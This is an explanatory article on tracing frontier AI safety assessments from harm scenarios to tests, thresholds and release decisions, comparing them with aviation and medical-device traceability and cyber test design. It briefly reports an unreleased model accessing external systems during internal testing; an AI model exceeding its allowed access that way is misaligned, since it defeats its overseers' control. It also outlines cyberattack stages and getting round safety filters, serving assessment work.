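# Tracing AI safety assessments from harm scenario to tests, thresholds and release decision

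## What the chain from harm scenario to release decision is

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. They then decide whether to release the model and with what protections. When they release it, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and the company's judgment of its safety. The assessment is traceable if a reader can start from the decision to release the model and follow the reasons back through the protections it relies on and the test results that made those protections necessary, to a written account of the harm the company had in mind when it chose the tests.

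### The documents

A system card holds only part of the chain from harm scenario to release decision. Much of the rest is in the developer's framework, often called a "frontier safety framework". This is a standing policy for all the developer's advanced models, and it covers which abilities would worry the developer, what protections those abilities would call for and how the developer decides. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists without a framework six more companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge from the 2024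 AI summit in Seoul.

A later survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has a panel of experts grade developers' safety practices on evidence up to June 2026. It covers only nine firms, so it gives no new total. It lists no published framework for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires a framework from its signatories.

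Frameworks vary in what they contain. METR found that nine of the twelve include descriptions of worrying abilities, and seven include a stated intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

The remaining document, the safety case, comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers are only starting to write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. For now, a reader usually needs at least two documents, the framework for the worrying abilities and the system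 card for the tests and results.

### The six links

The chain starts with a harm scenario, which is a written account of who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and what an AI model contributes. A developer's threat model is the set of harm scenarios, with their assumptions, that an assessment is meant to cover.

Suppose a developer writes down a scenario in which a small criminal group with ordinary technical skills wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The group can already get into a first machine by deceiving an employee, but none of its members can work from there through a monitored network to the hospital's critical systems. An AI model might do that part. Six links connect this scenario to a decision about whether to release the model.

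1. From scenario to capability. The developer names the ability that the group would need from the model: carrying an intrusion through a monitored network with no expert guiding it. It also records why it chose this ability, namely that the incident responders it consulted had seen small groups fail at this stage. In the developer's framework the ability becomes a capability threshold, an ability described in words at which the developer says that stronger protections are necessary.

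2. From capability to test. A test of whether a model can do something that a harm scenario needs is a dangerous capability evaluation. Here the developer builds a practice network with the monitoring that a hospital would have, and gives the model ten attempts. It supplies suitable tools and careful instructions, and uses a version of the model that does not refuse. This effort to bring out the model's full ability is elicitation, and without it a low score may only mean that nobody helped the model to do well. A quiz on security terms would be much cheaper, but people who pass such quizzes often cannot break into anything.

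3. From test to score threshold. Before the test runs, the developer fixes the result that will count. Three completed intrusions in ten will mean that the model has reached the capability threshold, because a group that can try many hospitals needs only an occasional success. None in ten will mean that it has not, and one or two will call for more testing. The score threshold is a number on one test, while the capability threshold is a claim about what the model could do in the world. The developer has to argue that the number is good evidence for the claim.

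4. From result to finding. The model completes the intrusion four times. Under the developer's rule this is a rule-in, a result that shows the capability to be present, and the developer records that the model has reached the capability threshold. Ten failures would have been a rule-out, a result that shows the capability to be absent.

5. From finding to safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, misbehaviour or theft of a model. The developer adds a filter that blocks requests to attack networks, identity checks for security professionals who want fuller access, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each of these closes off one way in which the group could get the ability. The developer then pays testers to get round the filter and records how far they came.

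6. From safeguards to decision. Some risk is left. The group might steal a professional's account, or find a way past the filter that the testers missed. This is the residual risk, and the developer compares it with the level that it has said it will accept. It names the person who decides, releases the model, and writes down what would make it reopen the question, for instance the appearance online of a reliable method for defeating the filter.

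Each of these is a link only if the assessment records the reason for it, such as why a particular test bears on a particular scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes the emerging practice of the Forum's members, likewise says that assessments should connect what testers observe to specific threat models, with clear reasoning about how the evidence bears on risk.

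OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* describes nearly the whole sequence. In it, OpenAI commits to developing risk scenarios, testing for the threats in them, and comparing the scores with performance levels set in advance. It does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level, and it documents why it accepts the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

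The step from result to finding is looser. OpenAI warns that some of its tests can help rule out a capability, but that a high score on them does not show that the model has it. The finding therefore also draws on expert testers and outside evaluations, and ultimately on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable because a test that approximates a real attack can overstate or understate a model's capability. But two people could reach different findings from the same results, and outsiders can tell why the developer reached its finding only if it records its reasons. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes taken the precaution of treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

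In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about its Astra model, OpenAI concluded that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can find flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. This finding closely matches the wording of the threshold for the highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI concludes that Astra therefore requires stronger safeguards.

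Anthropic commits to less in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table linking capability thresholds to mitigations, but the company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a strong argument at the time, and concedes that developers may therefore differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment. It intends to use its Risk Reports, introduced in 2026, to explain how capabilities, threat models and mitigations fit together across its models. Readers can examine the choice of tests in these reports, but they cannot check it against an earlier commitment.

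### Tracing forward and backward

To trace forward, a reader starts from each scenario and checks whether the developer tested for it and acted on the result. Suppose the developer in the example had also written a scenario in which a group uses the model to find unknown flaws in widely used software, but had run only the hospital test. The software scenario would be uncovered, meaning that no test addresses it. The reported results would not reveal the gap, because every test the developer ran might have gone well.

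Some gaps of this sort are deliberate. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to sway an election, among the four categories of risk in its governance framework. A forward trace from this category leads to no developed set of tiers and little testing before release. OpenAI explains that it considers its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after deployment to work better, though readers may doubt this.

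A backward trace starts from a test or safeguard and looks for the scenario it serves. If the system card in the example also contained a score on a multiple-choice security exam, the reader would find no scenario that depends on passing exams, so the exam would be an orphan test. It may still be useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers run general benchmarks to compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. A score used this way depends on the older model's assessment, so the reader would have to trace that assessment too. The developer only needs to state that the test is there for this comparison.

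Backward tracing matters at least as much for safeguards. A filter that catches requests to write malicious software might perform very well in testing but give little protection in the hospital scenario, where the group needs help moving through a network.

Tracing the chain in only one direction is not enough, because someone who starts from the tests will miss any scenario that has no test. Safety engineers in other industries record both directions in a table called a traceability matrix.

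### Four faults in a link

A link in the chain may be missing. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 *Index* reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so its thresholds do not bind in practice. Half a year earlier, METR had listed xAI among the nine developers whose frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment. Both can be right, because a company can write that it would halt deployment without specifying who would halt what, or which result would trigger the halt. The Institute also relied mostly on public evidence, and xAI did not answer its survey, which makes it hard to tell a missing link from one that exists inside the company.

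Other links exist but are unpublished. OpenAI's governance framework is the public summary of a fuller document that the company keeps for the EU Code. The passage on performance levels fixed in advance does not state the levels. Developers can have sound reasons for withholding such material, since details about tests for weapons or intrusion could help an attacker. It still helps a good deal if they mark the gap, and since July 2026 Anthropic has required its public Risk Reports to show where it has removed material.

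A published link in the chain may still be weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and companies hedged the most consequential actions with phrases like "may consider". The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its text suggests. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had similar complaints about threat models, thresholds and the triggers for mitigations.

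The hospital example also has a weak step, because ten failures are thin evidence for a rule-out when the developer regards three successes in ten as dangerous. If the model's true chance of success were one in four, it would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

Finally, a link in the chain can become outdated. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and in July it did the same for automated research. Any test its staff had chosen to fit the older wording then needed to be rechecked. Test results can also become outdated. OpenAI treats the capabilities it can draw out of a model at one time as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, because the tools around models keep improving. Entire frameworks may need updating too. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI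 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

### Traceable and true

A chain can have all six links in good order and still lead to a wrong conclusion. If the incident responders in the example were mistaken, and small groups mostly fail because they cannot get into the first machine, then the developer tested the wrong ability, however carefully. Because the chain is written down, someone who knows better can point to the link from scenario to capability and say what is wrong with it.

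A conclusion can be true even if outsiders cannot trace how it was reached. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The determination may well have been correct, but an outsider cannot repeat a subjective assessment and has to take much of it on trust. Anthropic did not rely on those assessments alone and also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

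## How safety-critical engineering traces hazards to tests

Like readers of a system card, regulators of aircraft and medical devices have to judge a safety assessment that other people carried out. Engineers in those industries have spent decades working out how to record which part of a design deals with each hazard and which tests check that part. Most of the theory comes from software engineering, where people began by tracing requirements, the statements of what the finished system must do.

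### Where a requirement comes from

In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994), Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein of Imperial College, London, investigated why companies still reported trouble with traceability when a growing number of standards called for it and vendors sold tools for it. Over a year, they reviewed more than 100 tools and research products, ran focus groups with 37 practitioners at five sites of one British company, and sent out two rounds of questionnaires. Part of the trouble was that each practitioner defined traceability differently. Under Gotel and Finkelstein's definition, which engineers still quote, a requirement is traceable if people can follow it from its origins to its eventual use, and back again.

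They also divided a requirement's life at the point where it enters the specification, the agreed list of what the system must do. An infusion pump, for example, is a bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its specification might require it to refuse any rate above a limit for the drug in use. An engineer can trace this requirement forwards from the specification to the code that compares the rate with the limit, and then to the test of that code. The engineer can also trace it backwards to its origin, perhaps an interview in which a nurse described typing one zero too many.

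The tools of the time mainly handled forward tracing. But most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability arose because there was no record of where requirements had come from. Gotel and Finkelstein traced this to a conflict between two groups. The people who could record a requirement's origin gain little from doing so and see it as optional, while the people who will need the record cannot say in advance what they will want to know. In practice, people who need the information ask someone who was there, but they can't do this once that person has left.

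Like the tools, research has focused much more on tracing requirements to code than on tracing them back to their origins. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) found that this gap remained when they reviewed 77 articles on the origins of requirements, published between 1992 and 2022.

### What the standards require

*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) lists explicit traceability requirements in the safety guidelines for aviation, space, cars, railways and medical devices, and in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. These requirements differ mainly in where the traceability chain begins.

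DO-178C, the guidance aviation authorities use to assess aircraft software, requires links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. An assessor can trace forwards from the requirements to find any that nobody has implemented or tested, and backwards from the code to find any that serves no requirement. The developer has to justify or remove such code because it may do something unintended in flight.

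Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, tracing starts with a hazard, such as an airbag that fires on a motorway. Engineers set a safety goal (the airbag must not fire without a crash) and divide it into requirements for the whole system, then for its hardware and software. They must link each requirement to the one above it, to those below it, and to its verification, the check that the finished part meets the requirement.

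ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, requires that a reader of the manufacturer's risk file be able to trace each identified hazard to the risk analysis, the controls, the verification of those controls, and the judgment on whether the residual risk is acceptable. Of the three standards, it comes closest to the six links between a harm scenario and a release decision. However, the requirement applies only to hazards the manufacturer has identified, so a manufacturer can trace every hazard on its list and still have missed one.

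### A traceability matrix for an infusion pump

A traceability matrix shows these links in a table. The invented example below follows the ISO 14971 sequence for the infusion pump, though a real file would contain many more rows. The harm is an overdose of a strong painkiller, which can stop a patient's breathing.

| Hazard | Analysis | Control | Verification | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
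| H1. Overdose because a nurse types the wrong rate | Could kill; typing errors are fairly common | C1. Pump refuses rates above a limit for each drug | T1. Testers enter 200 rates above the limits; pump refuses all 200 | Acceptable: a wrong rate below the limit is possible, but it does harm more slowly and nurses check hourly |
| H2. Overdose because the tube comes out of the pump and the drug runs in freely | Could kill; rare | C2. A clamp shuts the tube when the pump's door opens | None | None |
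| None | None | None | T2. Keys still work after 1,000 wipes with disinfectant | None |

H2 is an uncovered hazard. The design includes a clamp to control it, but nobody has shown that the clamp closes or assessed the remaining risk.

T2 is an orphan test with two likely explanations. A customer may have asked for durable keys, in which case the test is unrelated to safety and a note saying so is enough. Or an engineer may have remembered an older pump whose worn keys registered one press as two, so that 5 became 55. In that case, the hazard list is missing a way for a patient to get an overdose. It is worth asking who wrote an orphan test, and why, before deleting it.

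The table also helps when the design changes. If programmers alter how the pump stores its drug limits, the links lead from C1 to T1, which testers must repeat, and then to the judgment about residual risk, which relied on T1.

The table cannot show whether the test in a complete row is a good one. If all 200 trials in T1 used the manufacturer's factory limits while most hospitals load their own, the row for H1 would look the same.

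### Evidence that trace links help

Engineers recommended traceability for years before anyone published a measurement of its benefit. Mäder and Egyed (2015) measured it in a controlled experiment, reported in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*. They gave 71 subjects real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. The subjects sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on understanding the problem than on programming skill. With the links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

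This is good evidence that trace links help people find the parts of a system that a change affects. But the subjects were not looking for hazards, and they did not have to create or maintain the links, which is much of the work of tracing.

In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) studied how the completeness of a project's traceability links relates to the quality of its software. In *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation*, Mäder reported that traceability significantly affects a software component's defect rate. Such a relation is harder to interpret than an experimental result because teams that keep complete links are probably careful in other ways too, and that care may be what prevents the defects.

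Few organisations seem to have complete trace links, even when they know that a regulator will look. Rempel describes a 2013 analysis of the links that organisations had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration to get medical devices approved. All the organisations had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links, and links at the wrong level of detail. The reason for individual links was also very hard to understand. As further evidence that organisations struggle to produce accurate and complete links, Rempel cites "Mind the gap", a 2014 paper in which he and others compared software projects with the relevant guidelines.

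According to Rempel, teams rarely plan their traceability links and often add them as an afterthought. The links contain undetected mistakes and gradually become outdated as the software changes.

Programs, including language models, can propose missing links, for instance by comparing the wording of a requirement and a test. This could save a lot of clerical work. But a link generated afterwards is a guess that two items belong together. The guess may well be right, but it does not recover the engineer's reason for choosing the test, so someone who knows the reason still has to confirm the link and record the reason.

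### The argument that a matrix lacks

A safety case explains the reasons behind the links. Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher who did much to shape the method, gives several motives for using it in his slides *Safety Cases* (2011). One is that it is hard to judge whether evidence is complete when it is scattered and the arguments are implicit. Another is that developers know more about their products than regulators do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, warns that without a structured argument, a spreadsheet full of links to documents is "simply an unexplained collection of potentially irrelevant evidence".

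The manual builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is usually that the system is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. This claim is divided into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly, with an explanation at each step of why the evidence supports the claim.

For the pump, a smaller claim might be that typing errors on a general ward will not cause a serious overdose. The argument is that the limits block the most dangerous rates and hourly checks catch the others in time. T1 is evidence for the first part. Writing the argument down makes two gaps easy to see. T1 supports it only if the limits that hospitals load are correct, which nobody has checked. The matrix lists the hourly checks as a reason for accepting the residual risk, without evidence that nurses on a busy ward carry them out.

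In a similar example from the UK Ministry of Defence, a squadron might use its crews' logbooks to show that the crews fly often enough to stay in practice. The logbooks are good evidence only while supervisors keep checking them, so the safety case also needs evidence of the checks.

The manual recommends settling the structure of the argument before collecting evidence. People who start from existing documents tend to produce the best argument those documents allow, which may not be enough to prove the required claim. The manual calls the result an "apologetic" safety case and says the risk is greatest when work on the case begins late in development.

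### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that escaped during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, led the inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE's engineers listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, as number H73, but left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% unclassified when BAE handed the work over in 2004 and gave the impression that it was complete. The ministry's team approved the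 work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved it without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed the risk from H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says was plainly wrong.

These are two different traceability failures. At the handover, anyone who counted the open entries would have found the gap. After the team entered "Tolerable", the record for H73 looked finished, and a reader could have found the fault only by asking what the rating was based on. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes a hazard log as an auditable record of what decisions were taken, when and why, and the reason for the decision is the most important part of an entry like H73.

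Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he added that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

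In the speech, Haddon-Cave also warns anyone who audits such records. He quotes a railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. He also takes from Kelly a list of traps in writing safety cases. One is to claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably dealt with and refer the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward.

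Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to have a major role in writing them. He also proposed the name "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the assumption that the equipment is safe. According to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator that the government created after the review, ministers accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

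### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better drafting would be enough. She is the best-known critic of the method, mainly because of her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objections and puts confirmation bias first. People assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may never look for evidence that it is not. She thinks the regulator can develop the same bias by adopting the outlook of the people who present the evidence instead of opposing them.

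Some of Leveson's other criticisms are less well supported. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant at Noetic Group, objected in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she had not substantiated this. Even a well-documented difference would be hard to interpret, since offshore drilling is dangerous however it is regulated.

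The replies about confirmation bias are weaker. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked on the System Safety Mailing List (2014) why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from it just as badly. His question is fair and suggests that the bias is not peculiar to safety cases, but it remains a problem for anyone who has to rely on one. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

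In 2021, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accepted confirmation bias as a credible concern. They also acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases bring the benefits their supporters describe. Nobody has tested safety cases as Mäder and Egyed tested trace links, so the argument for safety cases rests mostly on reasoning and professional experience.

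Kelly's list of traps includes what may be the most practical answer to the bias, which is that a safety case needs someone able to build the argument and someone else able to challenge it. Haddon-Cave reports him saying that the second person is too often missing.

### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to AI models with little change, especially Gotel and Finkelstein's main finding. A capability threshold is a kind of requirement, and the harm scenario is its source. A developer that publishes its threshold and tests but no scenario leaves out the link between the requirement and its source. Software companies in 1994 already traced requirements to tests fairly well, and most of their trouble came from lacking that earlier link. A developer makes the equivalent of an "apologetic" safety case when it begins with the benchmarks it already runs and then looks for a threat that they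 might address.

The largest difference is that an AI model has no specification of its abilities. Aircraft engineers write each piece of code to meet a requirement, so they can trace it back and remove any code that serves no purpose. A model acquires its abilities in training, and nobody wrote a requirement that it should be able to move through a hospital's network. If it turns out to have this ability, there is usually no clean way to remove it. Training the model to refuse such requests may leave the ability in place for anyone who gets around the refusal. Testers can check the pump's clamp against what it is supposed to do, but they have to discover what a model can do, and they may not find everything.

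The hazards of a general-purpose model are also more open-ended. An infusion pump has one function, and its makers can examine how each part might fail. A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, and some people will deliberately look for ways around its safeguards, whereas a nurse who enters the wrong dose does so by accident. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it unrealistic to argue that an aircraft with all its capabilities is safe for every kind of use in any environment. A developer that releases a general-purpose model to the public has to make an argument close to that one. It can limit the claim to certain scenarios and a certain form of access, but then readers have to judge whether it chose the right scenarios.

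Finally, AI safety tests are proxies for the hazard. Engineers can set a pump to a dangerous rate, run it into a beaker and measure what comes out, which nearly reproduces the hazard. An AI developer cannot let a model help criminals attack a real hospital, so it has to use a substitute such as a practice network. An entry in the verification column of an AI developer's matrix is therefore weaker evidence on its own than the same entry for a pump, and the written argument for choosing that test matters more.

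## Choosing tests from a harm scenario

The argument for choosing a test is easiest to check if the developer builds it in order, starting from the decision that the result will inform. Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that makes security tests for AI models, describe a procedure for this in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025). In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and fears that it could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

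The official first narrows the scenario to infrastructure in their own state, so a state without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. The official also worries only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the target. These insiders can already program and already know the target, so a model that is good at programming or at researching a target from outside gives them little they lack, and the official can skip tests of those skills. These insiders don't know how to move between machines inside a network without setting off its defences, so the official needs a test of that. If the attackers were outsiders, the model's ability to research the target might matter a great deal.

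Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The last kind is easy to miss because the attacker may face no obstacle in any single case.

### Splitting a scenario into stages

The developer finds the ability that matters by splitting the attacker's route into stages and asking what stops the attacker at each one. The table shows the stages and obstacles for the hospital ransom scenario.

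| Stage | What stops the group now | Ability that would remove the obstacle | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get into a first machine | Nothing; the group can deceive an employee | None | None needed |
| 2. Move through the monitored network to the critical systems | No member has the skill | Carrying an intrusion through the network with no expert guiding it | Ten attempts on a practice network |
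| 3. Keep the hospital from restoring its systems | The experts whom the developer consulted disagreed | Not stated | None |
| 4. Collect the ransom | Little; other criminals sell this service | None | None needed |

The developer has a reason for leaving stages 1 and 4 untested but none for stage 3, so stage 3 is uncovered. If most hospitals can restore their systems within a day, a model that gets through stage 2 every time might still not help the group collect a ransom. The developer could find this out without testing the model, by asking hospitals how long their last recovery took.

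The developer should also record what the test at stage 2 leaves out, and whether each omission makes the test easier or harder than a real attack. For example, a practice network is easier to attack because it has no staff who might notice something odd. Testers often block internet access for safety, which makes the test harder because a real attacker could look things up.

A test may also measure a different ability from the one in its title. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test that asks a model to find a security flaw in a piece of code. The model may remember the flaw if it was in the training data, or look it up if the flaw is public and the model has internet access. In both cases, success shows that the model can use a known flaw, while the scenario may depend on finding new ones.

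### How Google DeepMind chose its cyber tests

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases its stages on real attacks. It uses a standard seven-stage division of an attack: researching the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, exploiting a weakness, installing a foothold, controlling the machine remotely and carrying out the final aim.

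"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, to select seven representative types of attack. These include phishing, which means tricking people into opening a link or giving up a password, and denial of service, which means flooding a site with traffic until it stops working. The selection favoured types that are common and severe and that AI seemed likely to make easier.

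To find the bottlenecks, the researchers combined Google's records of past attacks with a survey of ten of the company's attack specialists. The specialists estimated the working days and expenses each stage required in 13 major attacks, such as the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven attacks, and installing a foothold was a bottleneck in two.

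With so few cases, a single attack can change the averages a lot. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The specialists also had to assume that the attacker was as skilled as a typical security expert at Google. That assumption makes sense for a scenario in which skilled attackers use AI to attack more often for less money, but it is a poor guide to where a beginner gets stuck, since a stage that takes an expert an afternoon may be impossible for the hospital group.

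Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 challenges from Pattern Labs' unpublished library that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. That model is now well out of date, and they allowed it only 30 commands per challenge, so the total is not strong evidence of what it could not do. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks such as evading detection, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. Most cyber tests at the time concentrated on exploiting flaws, so a developer that relied on them would have missed what this model did best.

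### Uncovered scenarios and orphan tests

Tracing forward from the seven types of attack shows gaps in even this careful derivation. Each challenge involves finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection, or attacking a simulated network. None involves persuading a person or flooding a site with traffic. Some challenges bear on parts of such attacks, since a phisher has to research the victim and someone who floods a site may want to hide their identity. But a model could fail all 50 challenges and still write excellent phishing messages. A developer that cited these results as evidence about phishing in general would be relying on tests that don't cover that scenario.

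A smaller gap concerns cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. It is one of the seven types, and the challenges cover techniques for it, but the appendix on bottlenecks deals only with the other six, so the reason for testing it is missing.

The results also fall short of the framework's aim, which was to measure how far a model reduces an attacker's costs at each stage. The paper reports the share of challenges solved and adds a chart of potential cost reductions. A model that solves 40% of a set of challenges might save an attacker a great deal of work or almost none, depending on how long it takes to check and repair its failures.

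Gekker and colleagues give an example of orphan tests. Several research groups have measured models' cyber ability with puzzles from CSAW, a long-running security competition. Some puzzles test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze. A model can score higher on these without gaining any skill an attacker needs. A developer can drop such puzzles or report them separately as a measure of programming.

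A scenario with only one test may also be poorly covered. Test designers make assumptions about how a model will approach the problem, and a capable model may fail because it takes a different approach. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend overlapping tests, so that a result does not depend on one designer's guess.

### Estimating the chance of success at each stage

Some researchers also put a probability on each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital group has an 80% chance of getting into a first machine, a 2% chance of then reaching the critical systems, and a 50% chance of getting paid after that. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.8%. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 1%, while one that increased the second stage's probability from 2% to 40% would raise it to 16%, 20 times the original chance.

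A model that helps at only one stage can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by the present chance at that stage. This limit is 1.25 for getting in and 50 for moving through the network, so the developer should put most of its testing effort into the network stage.

The calculation multiplies any errors in the estimates. If each of three estimates is double the true value, the result is eight times the true value. A single number per stage also leaves out how the stages affect each other. For example, a group that breaks in clumsily is more likely to alert the hospital and fail later.

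*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain, such as the quality of the attack code that a model writes, and each arrow shows that one node influences another. Every node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that feed into it. When a new test result changes one node, the software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

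Test results alone can't supply all the probabilities in such a network, so Jackson and colleagues also use historical data and expert opinion. They treat an expert's estimate as if it came from observed cases, and the more confident the expert, the more cases it counts for. In the simplest version, an estimate of 20% that counts for ten cases is treated as two successes in ten attempts. If testers then see eight successes in 20 attempts, the combined estimate is ten in 30, or 33%.

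The diagram helps with traceability because it shows the reasons for a test. If a test informs no node, the diagram shows no reason to run it. If a node rests entirely on expert opinion, a test might help there. The same node can also serve several scenarios, so the developer can start without a perfect list of scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing. They expect early networks to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions, which seems realistic. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, so many nodes would hold little more than expert guesses, and the output could easily look more precise than it is.

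### What different kinds of test can show

Once the developer knows which ability matters, it can choose between kinds of test that need very different amounts of time and resources. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated benchmarks take days, and that targeted tests of a bottleneck take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It describes simulations of large parts of a scenario, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model, as extremely resource-intensive.

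| Kind of test | What it measures | What the developer still has to argue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model gives correct answers | That the actor could get these answers from the model and act on them | Low |
| Practical tasks | Whether the model can do one piece of the work | That this piece is the obstacle, and that real targets are no harder | Moderate |
| Human uplift trials | How much better people perform with the model | That the volunteers and their tasks resemble the actor and the harm | High |
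| Simulations | Whether the model, or people using it, can get through several stages | That the missing defences, materials and dangers would not change the result | Usually very high |

A more expensive test does not always suit the scenario better. If a model attacks a network on its own, a practical task on a realistic network closely resembles the attack, and a trial with human volunteers would add little. If a person does the work with the model's advice, the developer needs to know how much the advice helps that person.

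Scoring should also match the scenario. Gekker and colleagues suggest counting only complete successes when the concern is a model acting alone. When a human attacker could take over partway through, giving credit for each completed part is more informative.

In many cases, a developer will run cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. The Forum suggests running the largest studies periodically to assess the general state of the risk, then applying the results to representative models. The developer then has to argue that the model it is assessing resembles the ones in the study, which becomes harder as models improve.

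### What biology benchmarks measure

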